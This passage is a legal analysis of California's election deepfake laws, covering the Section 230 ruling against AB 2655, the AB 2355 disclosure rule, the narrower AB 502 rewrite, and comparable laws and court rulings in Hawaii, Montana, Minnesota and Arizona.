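The platforms' main argument relied on Section 230(c)(1), the rule about publishers. Everyone agreed that X and Rumble were online services and that the posts came from users. The dispute was whether AB 2655 treated the platforms as publishers.

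The leading case in the Ninth Circuit is *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). A woman sued Yahoo for failing to take down fake profiles of her that her former boyfriend had posted. The court held that removing content is something publishers do, so Section 230 barred liability for not removing it. But it let her pursue a separate claim that Yahoo had broken a promise to help, because Yahoo's duty to help came from the promise. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the same court told judges to ask where a legal duty comes from and what it requires the platform to do.

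*Barnes* makes AB 2655's removal duty very hard to defend, because Yahoo had also received a complaint about specific content. Mendez held that labelling also counted as publishing because it resembles editing and changes how a post appears. He found that the reporting channel depended on the other two duties, so he struck it down as well.

The labelling duty is a closer question. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit allowed a woman to sue a modelling website for not warning users about rapists who found victims through it. X Corp. cites the case for its general description of Section 230, although the website lost the appeal. A warning would have been the website's own words and would have required no change to users' posts. California could compare its label to such a warning, but the comparison is imperfect because the website already knew about the danger from an outside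 source, whereas AB 2655 made platforms examine individual posts and label them.

The platforms' other argument concerned only the reporting channel. Subsection (c)(2)(B) protects a service from liability for any action it takes to give people the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. Mendez agreed with the platforms that a reporting tool is one of those means, and that the state could sue them if it found the tool inadequate.

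This reading stretches the text. The subsection protects services that provide a tool, and a lawsuit under AB 2655 would have accused a platform of failing to provide one. The point could matter on appeal, because a duty to accept and answer reports is probably the easiest part of the law to save. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit barred claims that would have required Twitter to remove posts, but allowed a claim that Twitter had made child abuse images too difficult to report. But the reporting channel in AB 2655 existed only to serve the removal and labelling duties.

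### The ruling, the judgment and the stipulation

AB 2655 was due to take effect in January 2025, but the parties agreed to postpone enforcement until 28 June, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August that federal law preempted the whole statute and that no part of it could stand alone, although the Legislature had included a clause to preserve any valid parts. He called the scheme "antithetical" to Congress's aim of letting platforms moderate themselves.

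The US District Court for the Eastern District of California issued its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) on 20 August. In it, Mendez declared it unlawful to apply the law to any provider that Section 230 covers, but the injunction protects only X Corp. and Rumble. He declined to decide their First Amendment and vagueness claims "at this time".

The remaining plaintiffs, Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, had no Section 230 claims of their own. A week later they reached an agreement with the state, which Mendez approved on 28 August in the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). Attorney General Bonta and Secretary of State Weber promised not to enforce AB 2655 against any provider that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The agreement meant that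 the court did not need to rule on the constitutional claims. The promise ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

Three weeks after the ruling, California agreed not to enforce AB 2655. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, wrongly writes that the agreement came first and was the reason the court did not address the law. The final judgment is in favour of X Corp. and Rumble alone, although Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025), published the day after the hearing, reported a win for the content creators as well as the platforms.

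The agreement does not bind district attorneys, city attorneys or candidates, who could also sue under AB 2655. In theory, they could still sue Facebook, which would raise the same Section 230 defence and could now cite a federal ruling in support.

### The appeal

California filed its opening brief in the appeal, No. 25-6138, on 12 January 2026. Bonta argued that AB 2655 imposed an obligation on all platforms, whether or not they acted as publishers, and that penalising a platform for ignoring the law did not penalise a publishing decision, according to MLex's *California asks US appeals court to allow election communications law* (2026). The state also argued that platforms had no editorial discretion over content covered by the law, because they had to remove or label it whatever they thought of it. It stressed that platforms did not have to search for deepfakes before receiving a report.

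The argument about discretion is weak. As X Corp. replied in March, Section 230 prevents states from taking away a platform's choice about what to publish. If a state could avoid the federal law by making removal compulsory, the immunity would mean little. Describing the duty as one to "follow the law" has the same flaw, since every statute creates such a duty.

California has a stronger argument that the law did not require platforms to search for content. The law relied on reports, and platforms had to remove copies only after discovering them or being told about them. But the ruling in *Barnes* did not depend on Yahoo having a duty to search, so this argument is unlikely to save the removal duty.

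Alliance Defending Freedom, the conservative legal group representing Rumble, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the judgment on First Amendment grounds as well. It wrote that California had conceded in the lower court that strict scrutiny applied. It also cited the plaintiffs' expert Christopher Lucas, who concluded that deepfakes' effects on people's beliefs and trust are small or statistically insignificant compared with those of false text. California's expert accepted that research on the effects was limited. This evidence weakens the state's case for a removal law, though limited research can't rule out that a well-timed fake could matter in a close race.

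Eleven outside briefs supported the challengers, according to X Corp.'s law firm, Cahill (2026). No known brief supported California. The free-speech organisation FIRE (2026) and the technology policy group TechFreedom argued in a joint brief that Section 230 preempts the law. Press advocates warned that the law would threaten editorial freedom and endanger newsgathering, because journalists depend on material that users post. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stressed the value of uniform national rules for the internet.

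NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued that platforms would struggle to tell malicious deepfakes from parody and that complaint-based takedown systems encourage excessive removal. AB 2655 gave some protection against this, since an honest mistake about a post did not violate it and the standard of proof was high. But a platform would have to go to court to benefit from either safeguard, and it would lose almost nothing by deleting the post.

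The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have heard argument or ruled by early December 2026. If it reverses on Section 230, the stipulation will end and the constitutional claims will return. California would probably struggle to defend the law against them, because AB 2655 used the same tests of harm to "electoral prospects" and confidence in election results that Mendez rejected in AB 2839.

### AB 2355: disclosure by political committees

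AB 2355 took effect in January 2025. A committee that creates, originally publishes or originally distributes a political advertisement must disclose when the ad contains images, audio or video generated or substantially altered by AI. The disclosure must state that the ad was generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence.

Under California law, a person or group becomes a committee by raising $2,000 in a year for political purposes, spending $1,000 independently to support or oppose candidates or ballot measures, or giving $10,000 to candidates or other committees. An ordinary user who posts a deepfake for fun is not a committee, so AB 2355 does not apply. The law also seems largely not to apply to campaigns for Congress and the presidency, which answer to federal regulators. AB 2355 would not have required Kohls to label the Harris video unless his political spending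 or fundraising had made him a committee.

The Fair Political Practices Commission can ask a court to order compliance, or it can impose its usual penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. No penalty under AB 2355 or lawsuit against it seems to have made the news by December 2026, and the plaintiffs in the cases above did not challenge the law.

A disclosure law like this one is easier to defend than a ban because the advertisement still runs. The commission doesn't have to decide whether the ad would hurt a candidate, because a flattering fake needs the same disclosure as a hostile one. Unlike AB 2839, the law doesn't let rival candidates or offended viewers sue. Committees already have to state who paid for their ads, so adding one more line is a modest burden.

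Courts have been fairly receptive to disclaimer rules for political ads. Alliance Defending Freedom quotes *Citizens United* (2010) for the principle that laws burdening political speech face strict scrutiny, but in the same case the Supreme Court upheld disclaimer requirements for political ads under a more lenient test. The Ninth Circuit applied that test in 2023 when it upheld a San Francisco rule requiring committees to name their main donors' own donors in ads.

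A challenger would reply that those cases concerned who paid for an ad, while AB 2355 concerns how it was made. Mendez's view that compelled disclosures outside commercial speech face strict scrutiny would help the challenger. Even then, California could point out that disclosure is the kind of less restrictive alternative courts must consider when they review a ban.

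## AB 502 and other states: can a narrower law survive?

California revised its ban on deceptive election media instead of replacing it with a disclosure rule like AB 2355. AB 502, which Governor Newsom signed on 19 September 2026, rewrites the section of the Elections Code that AB 2839 had added. The new version is narrower in most respects, and it addresses the objection of viewpoint discrimination fairly well. But it still bans political speech based on its content, so a court would probably still apply strict scrutiny. Federal judges in Hawaii and Montana had ruled against comparable laws earlier in 2026.

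### How the bill passed

Gail Pellerin and Marc Berman, who wrote AB 2839 and AB 2655, introduced AB 502 in February 2025, four months after Judge Mendez first blocked AB 2839. Pellerin wanted to strengthen that law "in several small but important ways", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 502* (2025). The analysis lists CITED as the bill's sponsor and TechEquity Action as its only other supporter.

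The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the First Amendment Coalition, a California free-speech group, opposed the bill in a joint letter, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025). They argued that the First Amendment protects parody even when somebody doesn't recognize it as parody, and that the bill still covered people who only shared a fake.

On 29 August 2025 Mendez struck down AB 2839, partly for viewpoint discrimination, a problem the July version of AB 502 had not fixed. The Senate amended AB 502 on 4 September and moved it to the inactive file four days later at the request of Senator Catherine Blakespear. According to LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2026), it stayed there until 25 June 2026, when the Senate revived it and amended it again. The shorter time limits date from that amendment, because the September 2025 version still applied for 120 days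 before an election.

The Senate passed the final bill by 30 votes to 9 on 25 August, and the Assembly by 61 to 17 on 30 August. Both votes exceeded the two-thirds majority needed for an urgency measure, so the law could apply to the election on 3 November.

Nobody spoke against the bill at its last committee hearing, and members asked no questions, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Elections* (2026). Pellerin told them that Attorney General Bonta, who had lost the case over AB 2839, supported the rewrite. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026) announced the signing and presented the bill as part of a package against election interference by the Trump administration. Unlike some other bills in the package, AB 502 has no special connection with federal officials.

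### What changed in the text

| | AB 2839 (2024) | AB 502 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes of candidates | Reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects | Material to a voter's electoral decisions, or to public trust in how the election is run or how it turns out |
| Fakes of elections officials or voting equipment | Reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result | Material to public trust in how the election is run or how it turns out |
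| Period before an election | 120 days | 30 days |
| Period afterwards, for officials and equipment | 60 days | 38 days |
| Who can sue | Anyone who saw or heard the fake, candidates, committees, elections officials | The person depicted, candidates, committees, elections officials |
| Satire | Exempt only with a label | Exempt if a reasonable person would recognise it, or with a label |
| Size of the label on a video | At least as large as any other text | At least 4% of the frame's height or width, whichever is less |

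AB 502 keeps the malice requirement, the high standard of proof and the protection for online services. Candidates who fake footage of themselves no longer need a separate label and can use the AI label that AB 2355 requires.

For the November 2026 election, the old law would have applied from 6 July to 2 January. The new one applies from 4 October to 11 December, but only until election day for fakes of candidates. The new dates roughly follow the voting calendar, since counties must start mailing ballots 29 days before an election and the secretary of state has 38 days afterwards to certify the results.

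The change in who can sue is smaller than supporters described. Pellerin told the committee that the bill limited relief to "only those depicted in the fraudulent material", and the official digest mentions only the depicted person. But under the enrolled text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026), candidates and committees taking part in the election can still sue without appearing in the fake, and so can elections officials, including temporary poll workers. A court might read "depicted" as applying to everyone on the list, to match what legislators heard. That reading would be strained, though, because the law defines "depicted individual" separately and a committee is hard to depict in a deepfake.

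AB 502 removed ordinary viewers' right to sue, the part of AB 2839 that most worried Mendez. He thought it created a risk of malicious lawsuits. Some of that risk remains, since a rival campaign has at least as much reason to sue as an offended viewer. Someone who wins an injunction under AB 502 also recovers legal fees, but a speaker who successfully resists one has no matching right.

### The new test of materiality

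The new test largely removes the viewpoint problem. Under AB 502, a fake video of a candidate rescuing a drowning child or taking a bribe can break the law, because either might matter to a voter. So can a fake recording of an official vouching for a faulty voting machine. A challenger could point to the law's findings, which still describe "false, negative impressions" of candidates as a problem, but the prohibition itself no longer favours praise over criticism.

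This could affect how a court tests the whole law. In his 2025 ruling, Mendez refused to weigh AB 2839's lawful uses against its unlawful ones because he found that the law discriminated by topic as well as by viewpoint. But the Supreme Court case he relied on, *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), concerned viewpoint, so California now has a better argument that a court should do that weighing.

The test also deals with Mendez's main example of vagueness, a fake of a candidate calling for open borders. The video's maker no longer has to predict whether it would help or hurt the candidate, because it is probably material either way. It is still unclear how much influence makes a video material. If influencing one voter is enough, nearly every political video qualifies, since campaigns make them to influence votes. A court could borrow the meaning from fraud law, where a lie is material if it would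 matter to a reasonable person's decision. AB 502 would then be clearer than AB 2839, but broader in one respect, because it also covers fakes that flatter a candidate.

This neutrality leaves AB 502 more open to challenge on another point. Mendez had faulted AB 2839 for requiring only likely harm, unlike defamation law, and AB 502 doesn't require even that. It is a little closer to fraud law, but a plaintiff still doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the fake or was harmed by it.

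Hawaii's case suggests that a neutral test may not be enough. Its Act 191 of 2024 covered deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing "voting behavior", and the second phrase is close to California's new wording. Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down in January 2026, ruling for The Babylon Bee (The Washington Times, 2026). She found that it discriminated by content and speaker and violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments. AB 502 has the same weakness in how it treats speakers. Candidates can deceptively portray themselves if they add a label, but other people can't publish a labeled fake of a candidate unless it is satire.

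### Satire, labels and timing

The new exemption for satire adds very little, because AB 2839 already excluded nearly all parody that a reasonable person would recognise as parody. Satire that would fool a reasonable person still needs a label. In 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff doubted that the change would protect the bill from challenge, because the bill still placed conditions on satire. Kohls and The Babylon Bee would still have to guess how a court would judge their videos.

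The smaller label is a more useful change. Kohls had complained that AB 2839's lettering would fill his whole frame. In a widescreen video 1,080 pixels high, AB 502 requires letters about 43 pixels tall, which should leave room for the parody. Satirists may also use wording substantially similar to the official label. Mendez had cited a Ninth Circuit decision against a San Francisco warning that took up 20% of an advertisement. California can now argue that its label is far smaller.

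But Mendez objected to more than size. AB 502 still requires the kind of disclaimer he thought would spoil satire, and it does not create the general labelling rule he seemed to invite in his ruling.

The shorter period helps California argue that the law is narrowly tailored, although Mendez had not relied on the length of the old period. It also fits the state's best argument that counter-speech is not enough, which is that a fake released just before voting leaves no time for a reply. The legislature now makes this point in its findings about the final weeks of a campaign. But thirty days is long enough to rebut many fakes, so California would need evidence that corrections fail to reach voters in that time.

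California lost in 2025 mainly because it had not shown that fact-checking, lawsuits under existing law and other less restrictive measures would fail, and a new set of findings does not prove that they would. AB 502 also adopts none of Mendez's suggested narrower laws in full. It isn't limited to lies about voting procedures or to speech that actually interferes with voting, and candidates can sue without having been harmed.

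Mendez's 2025 order does not clearly cover the new version. It protects only the three plaintiffs, and only from enforcement of "AB 2839", so California could argue that the amended text is a different law. A new challenger could probably still sue Secretary of State Weber, because AB 502 lets elections officials bring cases and defines them to include her office.

### The 2019 law as a fallback

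Newsom also signed AB 686, which keeps California's 2019 deepfake law in force until 1 January 2031 instead of expiring at the start of 2027. The Senate had passed the extension 30 to 6 and the Assembly 63 to 14, according to LegiScan's *CA AB686* (2026). Berman, who wrote both the original law and the extension, told the August hearing that it was the minimum California should have and that Congress should do more.

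The older law now covers a longer period before an election than AB 502. Its 60-day limit meant it restricted fakes of candidates from 4 September to 3 October 2026, while AB 502 did not. Its exception for disclosed fakes also makes it easier to defend than AB 502, although a recent ruling in Montana casts some doubt on it.

### Montana's disclosure law

Montana's SB 25, enacted in 2025, looks more like the kind of law Mendez seemed to prefer. It lets campaigns use deepfakes with a label and exempts satire outright. State senator Janet Ellis, who carried the bill, told KTVQ that "it just requires disclosure" (*Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*).

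The Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) bars people and groups working in "an official election capacity" from paying for or sponsoring an unlabelled deepfake of a candidate or party on the ballot within 60 days of the start of voting. They can break the law without knowing that it is a deepfake if they should have known, which is a lower threshold than California's malice requirement. The label must state that the material "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". A first violation brings civil penalties, a second can mean six months in jail, and a third up to two years in prison.

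The definition of a deepfake was another problem. It singles out attacks by naming depictions meant to "injure the reputation of the candidate or party," but it also covers those meant to deceive a voter in some other way.

Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, tested the law with political mailers from his committee, Accountability in State Government. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) describes one set that used AI to show candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, and another that showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. Candidates and their allies complained to Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, and Bartel sued. The institute represents both Bartel and Kohls.

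According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, the commissioner conceded just before the August 2026 hearing that the mailers were protected satire. By then, three complaints had been pending for months. Bartel was investigated even though Montana's law exempts satire outright. California's exemption is weaker, so satirists there could face a similar wait in court.

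Judge Susan Watters blocked enforcement of Montana's law against Bartel and his committee on 16 September, three days before Newsom signed AB 502. The order is preliminary and protects nobody else. *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that she accepted they had good reason to fear prosecution because of the earlier complaints. She found that the law probably violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), which describes the law as aimed at negative ads. The conservative columnist Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, likewise attributes the injunction to concerns about viewpoint discrimination.

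If that is right, the ruling weakens AB 502 less than the 2019 law that California has just extended. Like Montana's law, the 2019 law requires an intent to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive a voter, and it lets people avoid liability with a disclosure. California could reply that its law lacks Montana's escalating prison terms, but lighter penalties would not cure viewpoint discrimination.

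Like California, Hawaii and Montana are in the Ninth Circuit. The Hawaii and Montana rulings do not bind judges in California, but lawyers will cite them. The pending appeal over AB 2655 may not settle the question, because the court could decide the appeal on Section 230 alone.

### Minnesota, Arizona and the national count

Minnesota's law has fared better in court, although judges have not approved its content. The 2023 statute makes it a crime to spread a deepfake without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. It applies during absentee voting and in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention. A first offence normally carries up to 90 days in jail, and a repeat offence within five years can bring five years in prison. The law has no separate exemption for satire, but it covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe.

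Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, challenged this law too, in *Kohls v. Ellison*. In January 2025 the district court held that Kohls lacked standing, because he labelled his videos as parody and the law did not cover them. Mendez later came close to the opposite conclusion about the same kind of work under California's law. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, ruled in February 2026 that Franson had waited too long to seek an injunction, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported. She had asked for one 16 months after the law passed, which undercut her claim that the matter was urgent.

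Minnesota can therefore keep enforcing the law while the case proceeds, but the decision does little to help California defend AB 502. X Corp. filed a separate challenge, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, in April 2025, relying on both the First Amendment and Section 230, as it did against AB 2655.

By September 2025, 28 states had laws on political deepfakes, but states may not be able to enforce all of them, as the later rulings in Hawaii and Montana show. The laws also differ widely. Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, sees no consensus emerging among them and no federal rules to fill the gap.

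Arizona enacted two gentler laws in 2024. One requires a clear disclosure on deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election and imposes civil fines on those who omit it. The other lets a candidate ask a court to declare that a recording is fake. In most cases that declaration is the only remedy, so the recording can stay online and the candidate can publish the court's declaration beside it. This is close to the counter-speech that Mendez favoured, but it helps only if the court rules before people vote.
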